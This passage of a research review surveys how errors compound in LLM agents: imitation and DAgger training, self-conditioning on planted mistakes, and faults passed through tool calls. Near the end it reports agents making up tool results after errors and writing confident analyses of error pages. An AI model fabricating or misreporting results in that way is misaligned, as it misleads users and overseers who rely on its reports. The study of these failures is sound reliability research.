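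Their remedy resembles DAgger. A student starts each run, and the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes the task. The student then learns only from the expert's part of successful runs. Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter student fixed 31.2 percent of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test. After training on another 3,000 complete runs by Claude, it fixed 36.0 percent. When it trained instead on 2,000 complete runs and 961 of the corrected ones, it fixed 40.0 percent.

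Learning from its own actions did not help the student. When training also included the student's part of each run, the result fell from 40.0 to 31.8 percent. Training only on successful runs that the student had carried out alone severely damaged its performance. Neither approach made much difference for the smaller student. Some successful runs contained long loops, such as reading a file in dozens of small pieces, and training reinforced the loops along with the fix. The experiment did not try full reinforcement learning, which also makes the actions in failed runs less likely.

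*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on two Qwen3 students, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. In its version of DAgger, the teacher and student each take some of the turns in a run, and the student takes more of them as training goes on. The teacher supplies the correct action at every turn, including the student's. In both on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, the student acts alone. Distillation moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, while reinforcement learning trains it only on whether the final program passes its tests. The table gives the share of bugs fixed on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

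| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The low scores for reinforcement learning are weak evidence about the method, because it used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods used 2,338. Much of the benefit of plain imitation probably came from learning to submit a fix at all. The smaller student model submitted one in 52 percent of runs before training and 98 percent afterwards.

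The smaller student fixed about 20 more bugs when trained with DAgger than with plain imitation, and the larger one fixed about 30 more. Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities were from the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. The gap shrank and then widened during plain imitation training, but it stayed low with DAgger and ended about 20 percent smaller than with plain imitation. This pattern is consistent with DAgger reducing exposure bias, though both students were weak by current standards.

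### Teachers can lose their way too

On-policy distillation lets the student practise in situations it reaches itself, but the teacher must then give advice in situations it would rarely have reached. *TCOD* (2026) reports that in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the gap between student and teacher grew with each turn. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the student's text became steadily less predictable to the teacher as a run went on, and that longer training did not fix this. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that the teacher's advice becomes less reliable after early student errors.

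*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between using training histories that resemble what the student will meet and staying close to what the teacher can handle. Most of the proposed remedies keep early training near the teacher's path. *TCOD* starts with short runs and lengthens them, while the turn-level guidance method lets the teacher take some of the turns at first. *SAGE-OPD* instead varies how much weight the teacher's guidance gets at each turn.

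The harm from a slip, u, may be fairly low in some of these tasks. *PivotOPD* (2026), from NVIDIA, traced failed runs to an early "pivotal" mistake and found that the student could often still succeed if a teacher guided it for a few turns afterwards. Ordinary on-policy distillation got rid of most runs that stopped before finishing, but failures from pivotal mistakes persisted throughout training. The student rarely tried the actions that would have rescued the run, so it had few chances to learn them. *PivotOPD* therefore has the teacher name the action that would have avoided the mistake and the actions that repair it over the next few turns, and trains the student on both.

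## Do models make more mistakes after seeing their own?

An agent's record includes its own output, mistakes and all. A wrong value in the record can spoil later results because later steps use it, as with the bookkeeper's extra £100. Mistakes in the record might also make the model more likely to make new ones, even on steps that don't use the wrong value. Researchers call this self-conditioning, and exposure bias is one reason to expect it. In the recurrence for errors, a wrong value carried forward is an old error with a = 1, while self-conditioning raises the new-error term d.

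### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured self-conditioning with a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total.

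The scoring separates new mistakes from those carried over from earlier turns. Suppose the total is 120 and the next word is worth −64. The model should write 56 but writes 66, which counts as a mistake. The next word is worth 46, and the model writes 112. The true total is 102, but the turn counts as correct because 112 is the right sum given the earlier 66.

Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, making them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Under the pⁿ formula, that means an average accuracy of at most about 95.5 percent per turn. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, whereas p is constant in the formula.

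The decline could have come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong while keeping the length the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

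Larger models lost less accuracy over long tasks, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the planted error rate rose.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode write out long reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever the error rate in their earlier answers, even when all of those answers were wrong. Gemma3 models given ordinary step-by-step prompting still made more mistakes after a faulty history.

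### A toy model of the feedback

A toy model, meant only as an illustration, shows what such feedback could do over a long run. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step is

q + b × (share of past steps that were wrong)

where q is the error rate with a clean record and b is the strength of the feedback. In the long run, the error rate and the share of wrong steps must be equal. Calling both s gives s = q + bs, so

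s = q / (1 − b)

With q = 0.02, the error rate settles at 4 percent if b = 0.5, 20 percent if b = 0.9, and 100 percent if b = 0.98.

However, the rate can take a very long time to settle. The table shows the average share of wrong steps in runs that start with an empty record.

| Feedback b | First 10 steps | First 100 steps | First 1,000 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
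| 0.5 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 5.2% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 0.98 | 5.7% | 9.9% | 13.9% | 100% |

Over 100 steps, an experimenter could hardly tell b = 0.9 from b = 0.98, though one settles down and the other doesn't.

Runs also differ widely around these averages. At b = 0.9, a run that begins with a mistake gets about 72 of its first 100 steps wrong on average, while a run that begins correctly gets about 7 wrong. A mistake at the first step adds about 66 wrong steps, counting itself. A mistake at step 50 adds only about two, because by then it is a small part of the record. Early mistakes lead to many more here even though no step uses a wrong value.

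Real models need not follow a straight line. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on long answers made up of many small items. When 15 percent of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the next ones were right. If this relationship were entirely causal, b would be above 3. But a hard problem or a weak model produces both early and late mistakes, so the true effect must be smaller.

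Amit and colleagues therefore also changed the earlier items directly. In their task, the model rewrites a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G. No letter's answer depends on another's, so a wrong letter can't be used as an input to a later one. Making correct letters wrong still made the next letter more likely to be wrong. Correcting wrong letters made the next one more likely to be right, but the effect was smaller. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters, which fits the toy model's use of the entire record. Accuracy also fell separately with length, but 95 percent of that drop occurred within the first 67 letters.

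### Checks, votes and shorter records

If old mistakes cause new ones, checking for them or hiding them should help. Sinha and colleagues tried both on the running sum.

The researchers first told the models to check the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models with step-by-step prompting improved at first, but the checks filled their context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited. They often failed at the check, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

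Having Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times and keeping the most common answer helped only a little. Even with as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have used, this voting was far less accurate. Voting removes mistakes that differ from one sample to the next, but every sample is based on the same faulty record.

A sliding window worked much better. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and smaller windows helped more. This works because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. In the Lisbon run, however, a window could hide the conference website from the agent, and hiding the mistaken booking would not cancel it.

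A window also shortens the record, so the experiment can't show whether the model benefited from seeing fewer mistakes or less text. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the record with splitting a task into isolated steps and found that isolation was the main source of reliability. But a model working on a fully isolated step lacks the context to notice an earlier error, so the method proposed in *LEAD* keeps some overlap between steps.

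### Three parts of one task

Adding up a list requires looking up numbers, doing arithmetic and keeping a running total. When Sinha and colleagues tested these parts separately, the models were nearly perfect at looking up words and adding two numbers, but slowly got worse at keeping a running total. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, instead scored several parts of a task within the same run.

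Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each one, it wrote a running count of the records, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's earlier answers stayed in its context. Serval completed 20 runs on each of two computers.

The parts failed at different rates. The count was never wrong in 16,000 steps. Copying and adding went wrong in 0.4 or 0.5 percent of steps on one computer, with no clear rise. Mistakes with duplicates rose from about 0.2 percent of steps in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second.

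The error rate also rose in runs that had made no mistake of any kind up to that point. On one computer the rate in these runs went from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and on the other from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414. Those are very few mistakes, and Serval calls the check exploratory. The task also gets harder as it goes on, because the model has more codes to remember and some repeats come 300 steps after the original. A rising error rate on its own is therefore weak evidence of self-conditioning.

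Serval then planted a mistake around step 100 by recording the model's own line with a count that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and added 1 correctly each time, so the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The error is a carried value, and the count shows no sign of self-conditioning. When a line stating the correct count preceded every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

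Irrelevant text also disrupted the count. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record, the count failed in every run on both computers. The effect on copying and adding was too small to distinguish from zero. In a 200-step version, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block, in 19 when neutral filler text followed the block, and in none when a correct reminder followed it. A single reminder after the first mistake was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

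These results come from one small model on an artificial task, and the reminders came from a program that always knew the right count. They still show that a model can lose track of one part of a task while handling the rest well, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

### From sums to agent runs

To look for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read a published collection of failed agent runs with notes on why each had failed. They counted failures in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes, misjudged its progress because of them or made plans based on them. They estimated that these made up 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld's household tasks, 33 percent in the simulated online shop WebShop and 20 percent in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

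The percentages show how often failed runs look like self-conditioning, but they don't establish that it caused the failures, because an agent that can't solve a task will also repeat itself. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective, which is why they relied on the running sum for their main result.

*The Cost of Failure* (2026) describes a controlled test in ALFWorld that inserted failed actions and their error messages into an agent's record but left the simulated house unchanged. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8 to 9. Only the record had changed, so the text of the failures must have caused the drop. But the drop was much smaller than the share of ALFWorld failures that merely resemble self-conditioning.

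Keeping correct answers in the conversation history can also do harm. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models did 48 multi-turn tasks with or without their own earlier replies in the history. Keeping the replies lowered success on the final turn from 90 to 69 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 35 to 6 percent for Mistral-7B. Llama 4 Scout fell from 96 to 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the replies were right and others wrong, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

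### Failed drafts of the same problem

Many systems ask a model to improve on its previous attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a failed attempt helps or hurts. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions, told them to check each solution for mistakes, and asked for a correct answer. The eight sets of problems covered competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. The wrong solutions came from the open-weight models that did best on each set, and the researchers kept only problems that those models solved only some of the time.

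Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the record contained wrong drafts, and often by more on the knowledge questions and the puzzle. The table shows results for 13 problems from the 2025 AIME. In the last column, the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft's answer was incorrect and must not be copied.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, with warning |
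|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 17.7% |

The strongest models' scores fell only slightly. With one draft, GPT-5 got 12 fewer of 208 attempts right on one mathematics set, and its score changed by about a point or less on two of the other three. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on mathematics, to save money. The drafts also came from weaker models, whose mistakes GPT-5 may find easier to spot than its own.

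Warnings helped some models but not others. Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B recovered much of what they had lost, but gpt-oss-120b did worse than without the warning. On the general knowledge questions, most models scored higher with the draft and warning than with no draft, perhaps because the warning ruled out one of the four options.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. This comparison favours the models because it leaves out every attempt in which the check failed. On the 2024 AIME problems, Nemotron-32B scored 93 percent in these attempts, compared with 84 percent with no draft. The smaller gpt-oss-20b still did worse even after recognising the mistake, scoring 28 percent compared with 52 percent with no draft.

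When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own latest solution, its accuracy fell with each round. The first solution was sometimes right, so the model was not always revising a mistake. By contrast, majority voting among independent solutions steadily improved accuracy. For this model, each revision gave the next a worse starting point, as in the toy model with strong feedback.

Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by training gpt-oss-20b to start from scratch whenever it found a mistake in a draft. After training, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose by 23 points on the 2024 AIME problems and by 2 to 7 points on three other mathematics sets, but remained lower than its accuracy without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

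### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues found that thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, but Cheng and colleagues found large drops in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled. Both used models from the same family, so the different results probably come from the tasks.

In the running sum, each earlier answer belongs to a different turn. The model can correctly add the next number to a wrong total without examining how that total arose. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the draft is a complete argument about the same problem the model has to solve. The researchers instruct the model to go through the draft step by step, and any part it reuses may contain the mistake.

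The tasks also differ in difficulty. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose problems that good models sometimes fail, whereas looking up one number and adding it is easy for a model that can write out its working. With thinking allowed, GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 words in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 432. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. A small rise in the error rate might not show when the steps are easy.

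In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) showed each model a record of it giving the same wrong answer several times, without any argument or correction, and then had the user ask the same question again. Accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 37 percent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong drafts had barely hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance in Cheng and colleagues' tests, but there the prompt told it to look for mistakes. Nam and colleagues gave no such instruction and limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens.

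Thinking therefore protects a model from its earlier mistakes in only some settings. It seems to work best when those mistakes concern separate steps, or when a strong model has reason to check them.

### Why would old mistakes cause new ones?

The simplest explanation is that language models continue patterns. They learn to predict likely text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. This would explain why accuracy fell steadily as Sinha and colleagues planted more mistakes. It would also explain why larger models did no better, since they are better at following patterns in their input.

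The strongest evidence for pattern continuation comes from cases where the planted text was not the model's own. Nam and colleagues tested seven small open-weight models after inserting randomly chosen wrong answers to four-option science questions. If the models' remaining mistakes had been spread evenly across the three wrong options, about a third would have matched the planted answer. Instead, 45 to 87 percent matched after the planted answer was repeated twice, and 75 to 99 percent matched after ten repetitions.

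Models also tend to repeat their earlier answers when those answers aren't mistakes. When asked an open-ended question 50 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different answers. When its context already contained five instances of it giving one of those answers, the average fell to 8.

Small agents also copy failed actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely a model was to make each of several tool calls before and after seeing one of them fail. The failed call was never the most likely choice beforehand, but afterwards it often was. The correct call, which usually differed from the failed one by a single name or value, also became more likely, but by less.

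Copying an earlier answer can't explain all of these mistakes, however. In the running sum, the next total is usually new, so the model has no earlier answer to copy. The wrong totals may instead act as examples of how to do the task badly. Sinha and colleagues compare this to the way models learn from correct examples in a prompt.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence that models also copy the structure of a failed solution. They used the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. To compare two solutions, they represented each as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After seeing a wrong draft, the models produced solutions closer to it than those they produced without one. This remained true after the researchers removed a prompt line inviting the models to reuse sound ideas.

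But a solution can be similar in structure to a wrong draft and still be correct. When the gpt-oss models correctly judged a Game of 24 draft to be wrong, their new solutions were generally still closer to it than solutions written without a draft were, yet they were just as accurate. The copied structure shows that the draft influenced the model, but it doesn't by itself explain the lost accuracy.

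Sinha and colleagues suggest that one reason thinking might help is that the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the record, so the model approaches each turn afresh. They saw no references to earlier answers in the new reasoning. However, the scoring measures each answer against the previous total, so the models presumably still started from that total.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Cheng and colleagues also removed the old thinking from their drafts, and accuracy still fell. Their drafts still contained a written solution, while the running sum left only a number, so the effect may depend on how much faulty reasoning the model can still read. Removing old reasoning can also do harm, as it did in Pai and Xian's MD5 runs.

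The other suggestion is that reinforcement learning trains models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. Nam and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning is not enough to stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones, at least in small models. With three wrong answers in the record, Gemma-2-2B scored 3.5 percent on hard science questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on other questions raised its score only to 4 percent, but adding planted mistakes to the training raised it to 34 percent. Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing on the same questions from either kind of training, though it improved on social reasoning when its training included planted mistakes. Training with planted mistakes made models better at ignoring bad answers but did not reliably make them better at correcting their own over several attempts.

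### The models of late 2026

Newer models still repeat their earlier mistakes, but less often. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos and then received a clue that contradicted their answer. The 14 open-weight models repeated the refuted answer in 29 to 65 percent of cases, and four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, did so in 15 to 29 percent.

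In at least one setting, the strongest models do better when they can see their earlier failures. *LEAF* (2026) tested language-model agents that control robots. After a shared first attempt, the agents tried again either with the full history or with none. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 45 percent to 62 percent without the history and to 86 percent with it. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 44 percent to 58 percent without the history and to 79 percent with it. Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also gained from the history, by 13 and 11 points.

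These agents could learn from failure because each task had a hidden cause that an attempt could help reveal, whereas a wrong total in the running sum gives no information about the next word. But when the agents learned only that an attempt had failed, they repeated the same flawed choice, such as leaving a clear lid on a container. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 recovered more often when the feedback also included a measurement of the error.

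## How do errors pass through tool calls?

An agent's record also contains the results of its tool calls, which the model didn't write. A calculator or a database doesn't become less accurate as the record fills up with mistakes, and it can return an error when a request fails. But a tool carries out a wrong request just as it would a right one. In the Lisbon run, the airline's search program returned an accurate list of flights for the wrong day, and nothing in the list showed that the day was wrong.

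*CTE-Bench* (2026) suggests how much an exact tool helps by testing models without one. The models had to predict a piece of software's responses over 40 calls, reading their own earlier predictions as they went. In the median scenario, the first wrong response came at the second or third call. DeepSeek V4-Flash did best, but its score fell from 67 percent on the first ten calls to 54 percent on the last twenty, and it predicted only 1.2 percent of scenarios without a mistake.

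### Long expressions with and without tools

Even simple tools can help with long calculations. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Without tools, a model had to work out the whole expression in one response. In the agent version, the same model picked an operator, and software fetched it with the numbers on either side. The model calculated the result, and the software wrote it back into the expression. For 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3, the model might pick the minus sign, receive 5 − 1 and answer 4, leaving 2 + 2 × 4 + 3 for the next round.

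On expressions with 30 operators, the agent version was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it was sometimes no better or even worse, because each extra round adds a chance of failure.

The software did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on whether an answer was right, so the gain must have come from storing the expression exactly, from giving the model one small calculation at a time, or from both. In Pai and Xian's MD5 runs, where code did the arithmetic, the model made errors in carrying the state.

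When GLM-4.5-Air ran as an agent, the number of expressions on which it made mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but the number of answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

It is harder to tell how well stronger models handle long chains of calls. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models Python tools for solving mathematics problems. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of calls rose for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed stable for GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the models chose how many calls to make, and GPT-5 used a tool on only 3.9 percent of problems even when it had exactly the right tools. Claude 4.6's results are better evidence, because it used tools on about two thirds of the problems and solved 98 percent of those.

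### What earlier mistakes cost

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose because of their own earlier calls. In each task, the model had to pass a number through a chain of tools. Whether the number was odd or even determined which tool to call next, and each tool used a formula hidden from the model to turn it into a new number.

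The researchers ran every task in two ways. The accuracy p is the share of correct calls when the model continues from a correct history, and g is the share when it continues from its own. The loss is

L = 1 − g/p

A loss of 0 means earlier mistakes did no harm, and a loss of 1 means they eliminated all of the model's accuracy. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B. The last column is calculated from the pⁿ model, on the assumption that p is the same at every step and that every call after the first mistake is wrong.

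| Calls in the chain | Correct history (p) | Own history (g) | Measured loss | Loss if every mistake is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% | 45.6% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% | 72.9% |

The calculated losses all fall within the study's margins of error, so this model's loss of more than two thirds could happen without old mistakes causing new ones. A model that gets more than 40 percent of its calls wrong will soon leave the right path, and the loss is large if it never gets back.

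ALLaM-2-7B had almost the same loss at six calls, 68.4 percent. The calculation gives 68.6 percent for six calls but fits poorly at two. However, this model tended to choose the opposite of what the odd-or-even rule required, so it wasn't really doing the task.

Stronger models lost little or nothing. Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps, and gpt-oss-120b made one new mistake. Llama 3.3-70B lost 19 percent at six calls, with a margin from 6 to 35 percent. At four calls, six of its seven errors came at the last step, where no later calls remained to go wrong, which may explain why it had seemed immune there.

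The samples were small. At six calls, they ranged from 65 tasks for Llama 3.1-8B to 12 for Llama 3.3-70B, with 40 for ALLaM-2-7B. For the strongest models, a loss near zero mostly shows that the tasks were too easy to reveal what happens after a mistake.

### Scoring against a path or against the current value

In these results, a call counts as correct only if it matches the corresponding call on a fixed correct path. Suppose a task starts with the number 12. The right tool would turn it into 43, but the model picks another tool and gets 90. Since 90 is even, the model then correctly calls the tool for even numbers and passes it 90. The scorer still marks this second call wrong, because the correct path calls the tool for odd numbers with 43 at that point.

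After a mistake, the model can't work out the number on the correct path because the formulas are hidden. It can match that number only by luck, with a chance of about one in 100,000 at each step. None of the 580 wrong steps that were followed by another step led back to the correct path, but only 0.006 returns were expected by chance. The data therefore can't distinguish a model that corrects itself a fifth of the time from one that never does.

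Noorain and colleagues fitted a model of how severely a mistake harms later calls, on a scale where 1 means every later call is wrong. The scoring rule had already fixed this value at 1, but the fit did not reveal that. It gave 0.92 and 0.73 for the two small models, and all the standard diagnostic checks looked normal.

The researchers then rescored the stored responses, counting a call as correct if it followed properly from the number the model had. Sinha and colleagues had scored running sums in much the same way. After a mistake, accuracy was about 15 percent lower than on the correct path for Llama 3.1-8B (margin 2 to 27 percent) and 32 percent lower for ALLaM-2-7B (margin 7 to 50 percent). The models therefore applied the rule less well after a mistake, which resembles self-conditioning, but most of the apparent collapse came from marking calls wrong even when they followed properly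 from an earlier wrong number.

The two scoring rules can be read as counterparts of forward and backward error, although Noorain and colleagues don't make this comparison. Matching a fixed path measures how far a run is from the right answer, as forward error does. Scoring against the current value is closer to backward error, because a run with one wrong number and perfect calls afterwards is an exact solution to a slightly different task. The analogy is loose because the altered number arises in the middle of the run and the scores don't measure the size of the change. But it does explain why one score can't replace the other, since an agent may make every call after an error correctly and still book the wrong flight.

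The small models copied numbers correctly, and all 389 mistakes that models made from a correct history were wrong choices of tool. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) likewise found far fewer errors in values passed from one call to another than in values taken from the user's request. A model that copies reliably will also copy a wrong value, so an error may first become visible several calls after it began. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) therefore traces errors backwards when it scores a run. For instance, an incorrect argument may result from choosing the wrong tool earlier.

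### Announced and silent failures

Tools can also introduce errors. A program that times out normally returns an error message, but other failures look like ordinary results. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent received a stored copy of a web error page, mistook it for content and wrote a confident analysis of it.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares visible and silent faults in 1,920 runs of 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Three of the faults produced visible errors: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the software silently altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Each fault occurred only once, and later calls worked normally.

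Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an announced fault and 58.8 percent of runs with a silent one. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of cases where the call had worked, so the 58.8 percent figure overstates how often they recognised silent faults. The three announced faults had nearly identical detection rates, although they required different responses. Agents seem to react to the error message more than to the content of the result.

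The next table combines all four faults. A run counts as recovered if it leaves the files, bookings and other data in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

| Model | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.2% | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 82.0% | 75.2% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5% | 65.9% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 78.6% | 74.6% | 38.9% |
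| Qwen3 | 84.0% | 74.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 67.5% | 92.6% | 44.2% |

Across the three pairs, the reasoning models noticed fewer faults and changed course more often, with no clear difference in recovery. The recovery rates require careful interpretation because agents' results vary even without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state 63.3 percent of the time overall, but only 41.7 percent of the time for each of the two DeepSeek models. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below the overall figure, to 39.9 percent.

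Silent faults appeared almost harmless by this measure, with 60.4 percent recovery. But Kraishan's software altered only what the agent read, not the underlying data. An agent could therefore finish with the right files and bookings and still give the user a wrong figure.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) scored agents' answers. In one example, a table shows that Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool reports the same amount for Store A. Checking whether the amount is plausible can't reveal the mistake. Silent errors like this lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent, even though the original tables were small and still available. With one of these programs, success on 34 numerical tasks fell from 100 percent to 32 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and to 68 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

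Whether the agents recovered depended largely on the data they saw next. In a test with 24 tasks, Tao and Yin gave an agent a second chance after a corrupted first result. With correct data, it succeeded in all 48 fresh attempts and in 47 of 48 reviews of the earlier work. When the data were still corrupted, it failed every time. Repeating a call therefore helps only if the second result doesn't have the same fault as the first.

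Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but they noticed no more silent faults than before. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes make up a result even when a tool returns an error message.

### Unreliable tools in longer chains

If each tool call can go wrong, longer chains should fail more often. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with faults such as renamed fields, lost arguments, timeouts and conflicting sources. Every task still had at least one route to the right answer. All twelve scored lower on tasks with five or more tools than on those with three or fewer. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

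| Model | Up to 3 tools | 4 tools | 5 or more tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 57.7% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.0% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2% | 46.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.2% | 43.3% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.3% | 43.2% | 39.9% |

Tian and colleagues see this as a sign that risks compound along the chain. The evidence is suggestive at best. Only 104 tasks had three tools or fewer, so differences of a few points could be chance. Longer tasks may also be harder even when the tools work, and the researchers don't break down accuracy with working tools by chain length. A comparison of task structures is more direct. The twelve models averaged 42 percent on tasks whose calls could run in parallel and 37 percent on tasks whose calls had to follow one another.

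On a sample of 200 tasks, faults lowered the accuracy of five models by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points. Describing the fault to a model after it failed recovered about 60 to 80 percent of that loss. Ten more rounds without a description helped much less. GPT-5.4-mini reached 84 percent with the description and 52 percent with only the extra rounds. Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck.

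Panthi and Abdelfattah built a program that compares each tool result with patterns from normal runs, such as prices always being positive. When a result breaks a pattern, the program adds a warning and a list of tools that might help. On 80 workflows with silent faults, the program raised the average completion rate of four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. In separate tests, a warning without the list of tools had no measurable benefit, and a more detailed description of the fault did not improve results further.

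The tasks may explain the difference. The fix is obvious once an agent knows that a field has been renamed, but an agent with a broken tool also has to find a substitute. In Kraishan's runs, too, noticing a fault was at most weakly related to recovering from it.

### Does the total error stay predictable?

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that, under certain assumptions, the total error over T tool calls grows at most linearly on average, and that individual runs exceed the average by an amount of order √T. They conclude that this rules out exponential growth.

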